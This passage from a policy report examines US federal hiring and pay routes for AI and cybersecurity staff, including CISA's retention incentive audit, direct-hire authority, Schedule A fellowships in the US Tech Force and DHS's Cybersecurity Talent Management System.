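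The department's inspector general investigated after a complaint in fiscal 2023 that officials were knowingly approving payments to ineligible staff. The inspector general's report, published in September 2025, found that CISA had paid more than $138 million in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA at Risk After OIG Accuses it of Wasting Federal Funds* reports that over 40% of staff received money, typically $21,000 to $25,000 a year each. Smalley reported in *DHS inspector general* that auditors could not break down all the spending because CISA's personnel office had not kept records of who received what.

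MeriTalk gave the fullest account of the findings:

- 240 recipients worked in support offices, in roles not directly related to cybersecurity.
- Another 132 held posts that, according to senior CISA staff, did not require unique qualifications.
- 348 people received $1.41 million in back pay that the rules did not allow.
- Two recipients were personnel officials who helped oversee approvals.

These figures do not support MeriTalk's further claim that most of the $138 million went to the wrong people. The disallowed back pay was about 1% of the total. If all 372 people in the first two groups received the typical amount, they cost $7.8 million to $9.3 million a year, or at most about a third of average annual spending. Without complete records, nobody can calculate the true share.

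CISA agreed with all eight of the inspector general's recommendations, which included narrowing eligibility, keeping auditable records and considering whether to recover improper payments. It said it was reviewing the $1.41 million. But within months it decided to end the programme. Cybersecurity Dive saw a staff document that set 4 April 2026 as the date for removing staff in non-cyber jobs from the programme and 30 September for ending the remaining payments. CISA said the programme had always been a stopgap until it could use the department's separate pay system for cybersecurity staff. More than 70% of its Cybersecurity Division was receiving the incentive, and an insider doubted that CISA could move so many people to the new system in time.

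The programme failed mainly because CISA paid people for belonging to a category, when the purpose of a retention incentive is to keep someone who would otherwise leave. A rule based on duties or certifications is simple to apply, but it covers people with no outside offers. Managers then have reasons to widen the category, because excluding colleagues upsets them. Some CISA employees defended the wide definition to Cybersecurity Dive, arguing that people who write strategy or warn the public about ransomware also need technical knowledge. That may be true, but it does not show that those people were likely to leave.

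Cutting payments sharply also risks losing staff. Several CISA employees said the incentive was a big part of why they had stayed, and the agency had already lost about a third of its workforce. An agency that pays retention incentives to AI staff could avoid both problems by recording, for each person, the skill it needs, the evidence that the person might leave and when it will review the payment. Keeping such records is easier for a team of 30 model testers than for nearly half of an agency. Certifications would be a poor basis for these payments, because they are weak evidence that someone can evaluate a frontier model.

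### How often agencies use supplements

Few federal employees receive any of these supplements. In 2017 GAO reported that fewer than 6% of employees at the agencies it reviewed had received at least one of seven special payments. That figure is old and covers all occupations, so it does not measure how often agencies now use supplements for AI staff.

Money is the main obstacle. Approval to pay a supplement brings no funds, and OPM tells agencies they may use supplements "with appropriate funding". In the GS-14 example, the Washington agency pays about $125,000 in supplements on top of the step 1 salary. That amount is 87% of what it would pay a second engineer at step 1, and a manager with a fixed budget may well prefer the second engineer. Even VA, which had help from the PACT Act, had to decide what work to stop to pay for its special rate.

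Many agencies pay for supplements with money budgeted for the salaries of vacant positions. Ron Sanders, a former chairman of the Federal Salary Council, told Federal News Network that most agencies have 5% to 10% of their positions vacant at any time but still receive money for the whole payroll. In a team of 20 GS-14 engineers in Washington, two vacancies at step 1 would free about $288,000 a year, enough to give two colleagues the full set of supplements. If the supplements helped the team fill both vacancies, that money would go to the new hires' salaries instead.

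## Direct-hire authority in the United States

Direct-hire authority lets an agency fill a competitive-service job with any qualified applicant, without ranking everyone who applied or giving veterans priority. This speeds up the job offer but does not change the pay. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 allowed OPM to grant this authority, and the rule is now in section 3304 of title 5 of the U.S. Code.

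### Who grants it and on what evidence

OPM can grant direct-hire authority if a job has a severe shortage of candidates or the government has a critical need to fill it. OPM's *Direct Hire Authority* sets out the evidence an agency has to send. To show a shortage, the agency needs recent evidence for each occupation, grade and location, such as vacancy counts, declined offers or failed recruitment drives. To show a critical need, it has to identify the event that created the need, such as a new law or a presidential directive, say how long the need will last and explain why other hiring routes will not work.

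OPM can also, on its own initiative, allow every agency to use direct hire for an occupation, and agencies then do not have to justify each use in advance. For information technology jobs, agency heads can declare a shortage or critical need themselves, according to *Direct-Hire Authority Under 5 U.S.C. § 3304* (2021) by the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB). MSPB hears federal employees' appeals and studies the civil service.

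Figures on direct hire often combine several authorities, because Congress has given the Department of Defense more than 20 of its own. MSPB counted over 28,000 direct hires of all kinds in fiscal 2018, but fewer than 7,000 under section 3304. The section 3304 hires made up around 6% of competitive-service hires, and most were nurses, doctors and other medical staff. Between fiscal 2014 and 2018, agencies used section 3304 for 22% of their competitive-service hires in information technology.

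### A direct hire beside an ordinary one

| Step | Ordinary competitive hire | Direct hire |
|---|---|---|
| Grade and salary | Set by the job's duties and the General Schedule | The same |
| Public notice | Announcement on USAJOBS | The same |
| Displaced federal employees | Priority if qualified | The same |
| Minimum qualifications | Every appointee must meet them | The same |
| Rating and ranking | Staff score applicants and rank them | None |
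| Veterans' preference | Moves eligible veterans up the ranking | None |
| Selection | Manager chooses from the top of the ranking | Any qualified applicant, roughly in order of application |
| Background checks | Required | The same |

An agency with direct-hire authority must still advertise a job before filling it, so a manager who meets a promising machine-learning researcher at a conference cannot offer the job on the spot. The researcher has to apply while the announcement is open. The agency can make a tentative offer as soon as personnel staff have confirmed that the researcher is qualified. The appointment can be permanent or for a fixed term, and a new federal employee normally serves a year's probation. An agency can also use direct hire to give a permanent job to someone already working for it on a term appointment, if it advertises the job first.

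OPM told MSPB in 2020 that agencies using direct hire should assess applicants in the order they applied and select qualified people in roughly that order, without further assessments to find out who is best. OPM reasoned that direct hire exists for emergencies and for skills so rare that an agency should take every qualified person it finds. But the instruction appeared in approval letters and a 2018 memorandum, not in the handbook that personnel staff normally use, and agencies seem to have mostly ignored it. Of 19 personnel chiefs who answered MSPB's questionnaire, 17 said their agencies used structured interviews for direct hires, and 15 said direct hire helped them hire the most qualified candidates.

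An agency that hires the first qualified applicant for a job testing AI models could miss a far stronger one who applies a day later. OPM's answer is to set the pass mark high enough that anyone who reaches it would be a good choice. This works only if someone at the agency can write a test that separates competent model testers from other programmers.

### The grants for AI work

Two government-wide direct-hire authorities cover most AI jobs. The first, for scientific and technical occupations, dates from 2018, and OPM renewed it in September 2023 and September 2024. It includes data science and operations research (the use of mathematics to improve decisions) at grades GS-11 to GS-15.

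OPM issued the second direct-hire authority on 29 December 2023, on the basis of critical need, to support President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. It covers four job types at grades GS-9 to GS-15: information technology specialists, computer scientists, computer engineers, and management and program analysts. OPM requires the analysts to work on designing and developing systems that use machine learning. An analyst hired to judge the risks of a company's model may not qualify, so an agency recruiting testers would be safer advertising for a computer scientist.

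Both grants stayed in force after the change of administration. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but in December 2025 Hinton reminded agencies that they could still use direct hire for AI jobs. In August 2026, OPM listed both grants as running to 31 December 2028, with no amendment since September 2024. OPM can end either one sooner.

### How much time it saves

The best comparison of hiring times comes from the Defense Department's laboratories. GAO's *DOD Personnel* (2018) measured the time from a manager's request to the recruit's first day for science and engineering jobs there in fiscal 2017. The median was 162.5 days for ordinary competitive hiring, 96 days (41% less) for government-wide direct hire, and 80 days for the laboratories' own direct-hire authorities, which have different rules.

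Direct hire probably did not cause all of that difference. Removing the evaluation of applicants and the manager's choice from OPM's 80-day model would save only 30 days. Ordinary competitions may have taken longer than the model allows, but the laboratories may also have used direct hire for candidates they already knew and competition for jobs harder to fill. The numbers are also small, with 146 government-wide direct hires and 122 competitive hires.

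More recent evidence is mostly opinion. In MSPB's 2019 questionnaire, 14 of the 19 personnel chiefs said direct hire made hiring more timely, although six said the process was still long enough to be at least a slight hindrance. OPM collects data that would allow a better comparison, but GAO's *Federal Hiring*, which examined appointments in fiscal 2014, found that neither OPM nor the agencies used that data to work out which hiring authorities were effective.

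### The AI hiring drive of 2023–24

The October 2023 executive order also set up a task force to bring AI specialists into government. By April 2024 agencies had hired more than 150, and applications for AI and related jobs in the first months of that year were more than double those in the same period of recent years, according to Federal News Network's *White House looks to add 500 AI experts to federal workforce* (2024). Nextgov/FCW's *Here's how the government's AI and tech hiring surge is going* (2024) reported that agencies needed over 350 AI hires beyond the 500 already planned. In October 2024 the White House put the total hired at 250, Lawfare reported.

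It is unclear how many of the 250 came through direct hire. Government Executive (2024), citing the task force's April 2024 report, *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government*, reported that about 30% of job postings for AI and related roles since the executive order used direct hire. At that rate, about 75 of the 250 would have been direct hires. But one posting can produce several hires or none, and the figure covers only the first half of the hiring drive.

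Most of the recruits were gone by the spring of 2025. Angelica Quirarte, who had helped recruit them, estimated that about 10% of the group, or around 25 people, remained (Bennett, *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*). She had resigned 23 days into the new administration, so this is an outsider's estimate, but several other former officials also told TIME that most had been pushed out.

The Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, dismissed hundreds of recent technology recruits who were easier to dismiss because they were on probation or fixed terms. Many people who joined in 2024 would still have been in their first year. Ordinary recruits also serve probation, so this weakness was not specific to direct hire. Others lost their jobs when Musk's team took over the U.S. Digital Service and closed 18F, a technology office that helped agencies build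 online services.

Government testers also risked losing their jobs. In February 2025, Lawfare reported a plan to dismiss 497 probationary employees at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which housed the US AI Safety Institute (later renamed CAISI). Deirdre Mulligan, who directed the White House's AI office under Biden, told TIME that the dismissals would make many people think twice about government work. Faster hiring does little to reassure candidates who expect to lose the job within a year.

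### Judging AI skill

Direct hire removes the ranking of applicants, but someone still has to decide who is qualified. Managers at the defence laboratories told GAO that personnel offices sometimes did not understand the technical jobs or the laboratories' special hiring powers. At one laboratory, the personnel office made candidates reformat their résumés. Another laboratory had to ask a university for documents explaining the layout of a transcript.

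Some managers may not know that they can ask for direct hire. The Federation of American Scientists reported that in fiscal 2024, 26% of hiring managers did not know about the hiring flexibilities available to them.

Having subject experts assess applicants may save more time than removing the ranking. rebuilding.tech's *Reforming Federal Hiring for Tech Policy Talent* reports that when the Interior Department did this, the average time to make a selection fell from 45 days to 16. The page argues for extending the method and describes the results as early data, so other agencies might not save as much. Still, the results suggest that an agency can speed up an ordinary competition while still seeking the best candidate.

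### Security clearances

Direct hire has no effect on security clearances. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a clearance usually takes two to six months or more, depending on its level and on complications such as foreign business ties. In a GAO survey of 16 defence laboratory officials, 15 named clearance delays as a problem. One supervisor was told that two recruits might have to wait another six months to a year.

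For a job that requires top secret clearance, the wait for clearance can be so long that direct hire shortens the total hiring time only slightly. OPM's model allows 64 days up to the start of the background investigation, and the average top secret clearance adds 174, for a total of 238 days. If direct hire saved all 15 days allowed for evaluating applicants, the total would fall to 223 days, a reduction of 6%.

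Interim clearances would save much more time, and some recruits can begin on unclassified work while they wait. The law doesn't require clearances to be slow. The Institute for Law & AI notes that political appointees have sometimes received them in weeks or even days, and that waits can shrink from months to days when staff know a case matters to the head of the agency. An agency can sustain that attention more easily for ten recruits than for a thousand.

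Direct-hire authority does not create vacancies. According to ExecutiveGov, for fiscal 2026 agencies without an approved staffing plan could hire only one person for every four who left, with the same exemptions as the 2025 hiring freeze.

### The AI Talent Act

The *AI Talent Act* (2025), a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress, aims to improve hiring assessments rather than widen direct-hire authority. Government Executive's *Bipartisan, bicameral bill looks to help the government hire more AI talent* (2025) listed its sponsors as two Democrats and two Republicans in the House and one senator from each party in the Senate.

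The bill would allow agencies to set up teams of recruiters, assessment specialists and technical experts to help hire AI staff. An expert could work with the personnel office to write a test for a particular job and use it to rank applicants. Agencies could share tests and lists of successful candidates, so a strong applicant whom one agency could not hire might get an offer from another without a new competition. Starting five years after the bill became law, agencies could rely mainly on automated self-assessments only if they published a reason.

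Sharing lists would probably help most, because small agencies rarely have enough AI vacancies to justify writing their own tests. But most of the bill's provisions are optional for agencies, and it provides no money or higher pay. The limit on self-assessment also adds little while the stricter Merit Hiring Plan is in force, although a later president could withdraw the plan more easily than Congress could repeal a law.

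The bill had made no visible progress by June 2026. The latest action listed on wtfvote.us' *AI Talent Act* page was still its referral to the House Oversight Committee on 10 December 2025, the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

### Veterans and the merit system

Some personnel staff in focus groups run by the Merit Systems Protection Board said managers could use direct hire to get around veterans' preference, which is a legal entitlement. Between fiscal 2014 and 2018, veterans made up 22% of direct hires under section 3304, compared with 50% of other competitive-service hires.

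MSPB cautioned that the two groups of hires were in different occupations. Many of the veterans hired by other routes took clerical and manual jobs, which agencies rarely filled through direct hire. MSPB's data suggest that this explains only a small part of the gap. Within professional and administrative jobs, which include most AI work, veterans appear to have made up about 22% of direct hires and 44% of other hires. Nurses and doctors made up a large share of those direct hires, so the gap for AI jobs could be smaller, but the concern is reasonable.

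OPM replies that agencies must still consider qualified veterans and should select them as they find them. This is a good answer in a real shortage, because an agency that hires every qualified applicant will hire every qualified veteran. It is weaker when an agency has more qualified applicants than jobs. The direct-hire authority for AI jobs is based on critical need, which does not require a shortage, and applications for these jobs rose sharply in 2024.

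Defenders of the merit system also object that direct hire departs from the principle of hiring people by relative ability. MSPB agreed that Congress had not designed direct hire to produce a better-qualified workforce. Yet direct hires were about as likely to stay for three years as others in the same occupations, which is some evidence that agencies were not making worse choices. In information technology, women made up 28% of direct hires and 20% of other hires.

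Public notice gives some protection against favouritism, but a manager who tells a former colleague when an announcement will open can put that person at the front of the queue. Having independent experts rank the applicants would make this harder, but it would use up some of the time that direct hire is meant to save.

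## Excepted-service appointments and the US Tech Force

An excepted-service appointment takes a job out of the competitive service, whereas direct-hire authority shortens the competition for a job that stays in it. The agency can fill an excepted-service job without the ordinary examining process, but the recruit has less protection against dismissal and often no direct route to a permanent post. OPM chose this kind of appointment for the US Tech Force, its programme for early-career technologists.

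### What changes when a job leaves the competitive service

Congress, the president and OPM can exempt jobs from the competitive hiring rules. The current regulation, eCFR's *Part 213—Excepted Service*, divides these jobs into schedules. Schedule A is for jobs that do not determine policy and for which ordinary examining is impracticable. It covers attorneys and chaplains throughout the government, and several kinds of temporary specialist. The Tech Force uses the part of Schedule A meant for fellowships.

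| | Direct hire | Schedule A fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice | Required | Not required |
| Veterans' preference | None | Applies |
| Length of service | Permanent or fixed term | Four years at most |
| Right to appeal against dismissal | Normally after one year | After one year with veterans' preference, normally two without |
| Permanent post | Possible from the start | Only through a new application |

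According to MSPB, excepted-service staff without veterans' preference usually cannot appeal until they have served two years in the same or a similar post. A standard Tech Force term is also two years. The statute, as published by FindLaw, does not count service under "a temporary appointment limited to 2 years or less". A fellow whose agency extends the term to a third year might therefore still have no right of appeal if the first two years count as temporary.

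When a fellowship ends, the agency may not convert the fellow to another federal appointment without competition, according to the Truman Foundation's *Hiring Authority*, which was written for agencies that host its scholars under the same rule. A fellow who wants to stay has to apply for a new job, perhaps one open to direct hire. The Institute for Law & AI proposed that the president give fellows who complete the Tech Force "non-competitive eligibility", which lets an agency hire someone for a competitive-service job without considering other applicants. Former Peace Corps volunteers already have it, usually for one to three years.

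### Forms of Schedule A for technologists

In December 2023, alongside its direct-hire authority for AI jobs, OPM authorised temporary Schedule A appointments for staff supporting the government's AI efforts. Such appointments ordinarily last up to a year, and an agency can extend them for one more. An agency generally cannot fill a post with another temporary employee if temporary staff have held it for two of the previous three years. The appointments therefore suit an agency that needs someone to set up an AI programme quickly, but one building a lasting team of model testers would soon need another authority.

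Other parts of Schedule A allow shorter or more specialised appointments. An agency with a critical hiring need can appoint someone for 30 days, and for 30 more if the work is essential, while it completes a longer-term hire. The combined 60 days is shorter than the average wait for even a secret clearance. University faculty can fill scientific or analytical posts for up to 130 working days a year, and researchers with doctorates can stay for up to two years if the National Research Council refers them.

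The fellowship provision is broader. It covers programmes that recruit from a limited pool of applicants, including exchanges with industry, and allows appointments of up to four years.

### How a Tech Force hire works

OPM announced the Tech Force on 15 December 2025. OPM director Scott Kupor generally counts people with fewer than five to seven years' experience as early-career, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s Tech Force treads familiar ground for former government tech leaders*. Some veterans of earlier government technology teams objected that such recruits would struggle with the bureaucracy. A former U.S. Digital Service recruiter said the service had looked for people with at least ten years' experience.

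The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Tech Force Fellowship Program* (2026) sets out the hiring process. Applicants either register on the Tech Force website or are nominated by a partner company. Nominees get a link to a separate, unlisted job announcement. Applicants take a standardised technical test, and those who pass go through a résumé review and then pass/fail interviews. OPM puts the successful candidates on a shared certificate, a list from which any participating agency can hire. An agency may interview candidates again before making an offer. It appoints the fellows, assigns their work and pays them from its own budget. Terms last up to two years, and the agency can extend them to four.

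Schedule A allowed OPM to skip the public announcement. OPM advertised the jobs and tested applicants anyway, which made hiring somewhat slower but gave OPM better evidence of skill and opened the jobs to more people. The unlisted announcements for company nominees work against that wider access.

The Commerce Department includes NIST, and therefore CAISI. Its rules mainly cover information technology specialists, but they also allow computer scientists and include work on AI models and governance. CAISI could probably use a Tech Force fellowship to hire a model tester, even though the programme focuses on modernisation.

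### What fellows earn

OPM advertised salaries of $150,000 to $200,000, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Launches US Tech Force to Recruit Early Career Talent*. On launch day, Kupor told reporters that most recruits would start at GS-13 or GS-14 and earn about $130,000 to $195,000, as Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* reported.

Kupor's range closely matches the 2025 pay tables. The General Schedule ceiling that year was $195,200, according to TTS's *Compensation and benefits*, a guide from a federal technology office. The lowest GS-13 salary in San Francisco was about $132,000. The advertised range looks like GS-14 pay alone, rounded. In 2026, GS-14 pay runs from $143,913 at step 1 in Washington to the $197,200 ceiling in San Francisco. No fellow on the General Schedule can earn a salary of $200,000, though a bonus could take total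 pay above that.

By June 2026, all the Tech Force jobs on OPM's lists were GS-14 posts in the Washington area. A fellow who starts at step 1 earns about $6,000 less than the advertised minimum of $150,000. To pay that much, the agency has to justify starting the fellow at step 3, which pays about $153,500.

This is still high pay for a junior federal employee. The U.S. Digital Corps, an earlier fellowship for young technologists, hired at GS-9 and paid $86,000 in Washington, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). Starting a step 1 recruit in Washington at GS-14 instead of GS-13 narrows the base-salary gap with OpenAI's lowest-paid researchers from 50% to 41%.

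The higher grade also raises a problem, because grades are supposed to reflect the difficulty of the work. A person familiar with the programme told Nextgov/FCW that candidates lacked the experience and skills typical of GS-14 staff, and wondered how their pay would affect colleagues' morale. Kupor argues that a 22-year-old with the technical ability of a GS-15 employee should be paid like one. A coding test is better evidence of programming ability than years of service, but it does not measure judgement about how an agency operates, which GS-14 work usually also requires.

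### From 35,000 expressions of interest to 500 fellows

| Stage | Date in 2026 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed interest | By March | 35,000 |
| Applied | By March | Just under 10,000 |
| On shared lists | Mid-April | 717 |
| On shared lists | 2 June | 911 |
| Hired | Late May | 180 to 200 |
| At work | Late May | About 10 |
| At work | June | About 60 |
| At work | Mid-November | About 500 |

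The application figures come from Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates* (2026). The April lists had 353 software engineers, 201 data scientists and a third group of 163, according to The Jackpot's *OPM Is Floating Hundreds of Tech Force Candidates to Agencies*, which reproduces a FedScoop report. The June total is the sum of three lists in a memorandum, *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* (Kupor, 2026).

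OPM's part went fairly quickly. Applications closed on 2 February, after an extension, and agencies received the first lists of applicants in March. About 9% of applicants had reached a list by June. The first fellow started work in early May, about three months after the deadline, and most others waited much longer.

The published figures do not separate offers from acceptances, and officials have used words like "hired" and "recruited" loosely. In April the Treasury's chief information officer, Sam Corcos, wrote on social media that he had recruited more than 100 people from the Tech Force. Only about ten fellows across the government had started by late May, so nearly all of his recruits must still have been waiting to start, and some may not have accepted an offer.

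The Tech Force initially aimed to hire 1,000 people by the end of March. In May the programme's director, Kevin Hennecken, said the goal was 300 to 500 workers by the end of summer, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026). The latest count is about 500, which Kupor gave on 17 November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). That is half the original target nearly eight months after the original deadline, but twice as many people as the 2023–24 AI hiring drive had brought in after a year. An OPM spokesperson told FedScoop that the programme would still reach its goal.

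### Why agencies were slow to hire from the lists

Most of the delay came after OPM had finished screening. In his June memorandum, Kupor told agencies to remove barriers to quick selection and named five: finding people for interview panels, classifying jobs, confirming funding, starting security checks and onboarding new hires.

Funding is a barrier because Congress gave the programme no money of its own. At GS-14 step 1 in Washington, 1,000 fellows would cost agencies about $144 million a year in salaries alone. OPM can exempt fellows from limits on an agency's headcount, but the agency still has to pay them. Agencies had little time to plan for this cost because OPM announced the programme two and a half months into the fiscal year. FEDmanager's *OPM Pushes Agencies to Prioritize Tech Hiring in New Workforce Planning Guidance* (2026) reported that OPM told agencies to reserve posts and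 money for technology recruits for the following year.

Interviews cause delay because each agency runs its own. *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End*, a Federation of American Scientists essay by a former White House budget official, describes the same problem in earlier shared hiring. Agencies did not trust tests they had not designed, so they screened candidates again. Some asked for candidates and then lost the funding or no longer needed them, and some managers never heard that the shared candidate list existed. The essay recommends that agencies commit funded posts before recruitment begins, hold interviews on the same days and make offers within 48 hours.

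The diagnosis dates from spring 2026, before the Tech Force's outcome was known, but the program's later progress fits it. Eric Sidle, chief information officer at the Department of Housing and Urban Development, praised the candidates and said he would hire 50 to 100 of them if he could. Yet in late May, more than two months after the first lists came out, his department was just starting background checks on the people it had selected. Security clearances then add months for some posts.

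Personnel offices were also unsure which rules applied. Agencies must normally give priority to qualified federal employees who have been laid off, and Kupor said OPM had to explain that this requirement does not apply to the Tech Force. Veterans' preference does apply, and Pete Waterman, who runs the government's cloud security programme, wrote in an August post that it had made Tech Force hiring difficult. His agency temporarily put him on leave after the post. His complaint is plausible, because pass/fail interviews produce no scores, so an agency has little basis for ranking a stronger non-veteran above a qualified veteran. Direct-hire authority would have avoided this problem.

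According to *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026), OPM now plans more recruitment for particular departments. It launched a version of the Tech Force for NASA in March, and the Pentagon started its own "War Force" under the programme in June (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). A department that recruits for its own projects has more reason to set money and interviewers aside in advance. But as more departments do this, they share less of the work of testing candidates.

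### The Presidential Management Fellows

The older Presidential Management Fellows programme, which recruited early-career staff from many disciplines until the government ended it in 2025, had a similar weakness. OPM vetted applicants and chose finalists (825 in 2024), and agencies decided whom to hire. Over the programme's last ten years, on average about half the finalists never obtained a federal post, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, which discouraged hiring, and slow hiring probably led some finalists to take other jobs.

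The Tech Force has had a similar success rate so far. Its 500 fellows equal 55% of the 911 candidates on the June lists, and the true share is lower if OPM has added names since. Agencies are still hiring, so the share could rise, but candidates who can pass a coding test can usually find other work while they wait. If half of all listed candidates eventually start, OPM needs about 2,000 names to fill 1,000 posts.

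### Politicised screening and easier dismissal

Critics of the administration's hiring reforms worry that the administration will select people for their politics. Their main evidence is the Merit Hiring Plan's essay question about the president's executive orders. Workers have challenged such questions in court as a "loyalty test" that discourages some people from applying. OPM (2025) also asked each agency to name both a non-career appointee and a member of its hiring team to lead early-career recruitment. Kupor has said he wants personnel chiefs and senior political officials to work more closely so they can settle hiring questions faster.

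OPM replies that it selects on merit. Kupor said it cares less about where recruits come from than whether they can do the job and want to work on the projects. The screening process partly supports this, since the Commerce Department's list of steps includes no political test and a commercial coding assessment would reveal little about a candidate's political loyalty. Political influence could enter more easily when an agency picks from the shared list, because the candidates have all passed and look similar on paper, and an appointee may help to choose. There is no public evidence that this has happened in the Tech Force. OPM could make the charge easier to test by publishing how many candidates each agency interviewed and why it rejected candidates.

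Politics may also affect who applies. Amy Paris, a former product manager at the U.S. Digital Service, suggested to FedScoop that the programme might be seeking junior staff because experienced people would see the government as too risky an employer. Kupor rejected criticism of the focus on junior staff. He said that dismissals of probationary staff had affected fewer than 7,000 people, and he doubted that agencies had dismissed AI specialists they wanted to keep. That doubt is hard to share, because most of the 2023–24 recruits had gone by spring 2025.

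The concern about dismissal has a firmer basis in the rules. The Commerce Department can end a fellowship early for misconduct, poor performance, completion of the project or "administrative reasons", a term broad enough to cover a change of priorities. Kupor argues that young technologists do not expect a 30-year government career, and partner companies have promised to consider former fellows for jobs. This is a reasonable answer for fellows who complete the two years, but it offers little to one who moves to Washington and loses the job after six months.

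OPM's *Schedule Policy/Career Implementation Guidance Memorandum* defends weaker job protection for career staff who influence policy, arguing that they should not be able to use dismissal procedures to avoid answering to the president. This argument does not apply to Tech Force fellows, because Schedule A excludes jobs that determine policy. The case for their weaker protection rests on speed and the temporary nature of the work. That case is less convincing for fellows who test models than for those who rebuild a benefits website, because testers may have to report results that a company or a political appointee would prefer not to hear.

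## The separate pay system for cybersecurity staff at Homeland Security

Tech Force fellows work outside the competitive service but still earn General Schedule pay. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) created its Cybersecurity Talent Management System (CTMS) to hire staff outside both systems. CTMS has its own tests, career levels and salaries, and is probably the most ambitious attempt by a US agency to take technical staff off the General Schedule. Congress authorised it in December 2014 and DHS opened it in November 2021. By May 2024, DHS had used it to hire 189 people and had nearly 2,000 cybersecurity vacancies.

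### How the system replaces grades

The 2014 law lets the secretary of homeland security run a personnel system for cybersecurity staff that is exempt from much of the ordinary law on hiring and pay. The regulation that set it up, DHS's *Cybersecurity Talent Management System* (CTMS, 2021), created a type of excepted-service job called a "qualified position". Instead of grading the job, as the General Schedule does, DHS tests applicants' skills and uses the results to set their career level and salary, so two people could join the same team at different levels.

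The system has five career tracks: entry, developmental, technical, leadership and executive. Most experienced AI staff would belong in the technical track, which has four levels. DHS compares its levels to General Schedule grades, but it can revise its levels as the work changes without waiting for OPM to rewrite a standard.

Applicants do not need a degree, but experience still counts, so the tests add to credentials more than they replace them. DHS's *Career Level Guide* (2025) lists five or more years of cybersecurity work as typical for a senior specialist, the lowest technical level, and 15 or more for a senior principal specialist, the highest.

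DHS can make permanent or fixed-term appointments. It can renew a fixed term more than once, which gives it more freedom than the four-year limit on Tech Force fellowships allows.

### What the system pays

DHS studies the market for cybersecurity staff and sets their salaries within a standard range or, in limited circumstances, an extended one. A local supplement replaces locality pay and adds 10% in Washington. The highest typical starting salary in DHS's *Career Tracks* is $239,500, for executives, or $263,450 with the Washington supplement. DHS can offer more to widely recognised technical experts and industry leaders.

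DHS's *Data Science* (2026), a June vacancy notice covering AI specialists, lists typical starting salaries for the four technical levels. The table adds the Washington supplement and shows the General Schedule grade closest in pay.

| Technical level | Typical experience | Starting salary in Washington | Nearest equivalent in Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior specialist | 5+ years | $117,370 to $151,800 | GS-13: $121,785 to $158,322 |
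| Staff specialist | 8+ years | $142,670 to $179,300 | GS-14: $143,913 to $187,093 |
| Principal specialist | 12+ years | $170,060 to $216,150 | GS-15: $169,279 to $197,200 |
| Senior principal specialist | 15+ years | $187,660 to $235,950 | SL or ST post: $151,661 to $228,000 |

At the first two levels, CTMS salaries are slightly lower than General Schedule salaries. A recruit may still earn more under CTMS, because General Schedule staff ordinarily start at step 1. A staff specialist who starts at the top of the typical range earns about $35,000 more than a new GS-14 employee at step 1. But an agency can match that salary without a new personnel system by starting the GS-14 recruit at a higher step.

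The system's clear advantage over the General Schedule is at its most senior levels, where a principal specialist can start at almost $19,000 above the General Schedule ceiling and a senior principal specialist at almost $39,000 above it. The senior principal's $235,950 is still less than the lowest base salary in OpenAI's visa filings for researchers. It is 66% below the highest, $685,000, while the General Schedule ceiling is 71% below.

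The salaries also seem to follow the General Schedule more closely than the market. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the lowest typical starting salary at each technical level rose by 1%, the same as the General Schedule raise of January 2026. The match could be a coincidence, but one might expect a system designed to track the labour market to move differently.

### One applicant, from test to pay rise

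Suppose a data scientist with nine years of security experience answers the June 2026 notice, which was open for 11 days. She uploads a résumé and answers questions about her experience. DHS then sends her two online tests, which take about 90 minutes together and require no knowledge of cybersecurity. One asks about her working preferences, and the other simulates work situations to see how she communicates and analyses information.

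If she passes, she books a supervised technical test at an assessment centre. The test presents realistic security problems in her specialism and takes about 90 minutes, with a limit of two and a half hours. These tests replace the self-rating questionnaires common in federal hiring, according to DHS's *Resources*. Staff then check her résumé to confirm she has the experience she described.

An applicant's test results remain valid for a year. In some specialisms, DHS also puts people who pass into a talent pool, from which its organisations can fill later vacancies without retesting them. The team an applicant might join interviews her and makes a tentative offer that includes her level and salary. She must then pass a drug test and a background investigation for a security clearance before she gets a final offer and a start date.

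The data scientist may have to serve three years' probation. She gets no automatic pay rises, and length of service does not count towards a raise. Her managers review her "mission impact", meaning how much her skills have contributed to the department's security work. If they judge it high, DHS can raise her salary permanently, pay a one-off bonus or give her extra paid leave. A GS-14 colleague in Washington with acceptable performance gets a step increase of about $4,800 after the first year, while the data scientist could get more than that or nothing.

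### A slow first three years

The first hire took six months, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS CIO Eric Hysen Aims to Grow Cybersecurity Hiring Program*.

| Date | Hires since November 2021 |
|---|---|
| May 2022 | 1 |
| August 2022 | About 4 |
| End of September 2022 | 21 |
| April 2023 | About 80 |
| May 2024 | 189 |

DHS had hoped to make 150 offers in the first fiscal year, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires* (2023). The jump from four hires in August to 21 a month later is surprisingly large, but the higher number may include people who had accepted jobs but not started.

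The system had plenty of applicants. Eric Hysen, then the department's chief information officer, told a House committee in June 2024 that nearly 25,000 people had applied and that the pool of people who had passed the tests numbered more than 1,000 (Hysen, 2024, *Testimony of Eric Hysen*). The department had made just over 345 initial offers, equal to about 1.4% of applications. Only about 55% of those offers had led to someone starting work. The rest include people who were still waiting for clearance and any who declined or failed the checks.

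Although the system offers high salaries, over half of the recruits were at the entry and developmental levels, where typical starting salaries now range from $67,900 to $108,000 before any local supplement. Forty-six recruits had taken part in an early-career honours programme.

### Why it took so long

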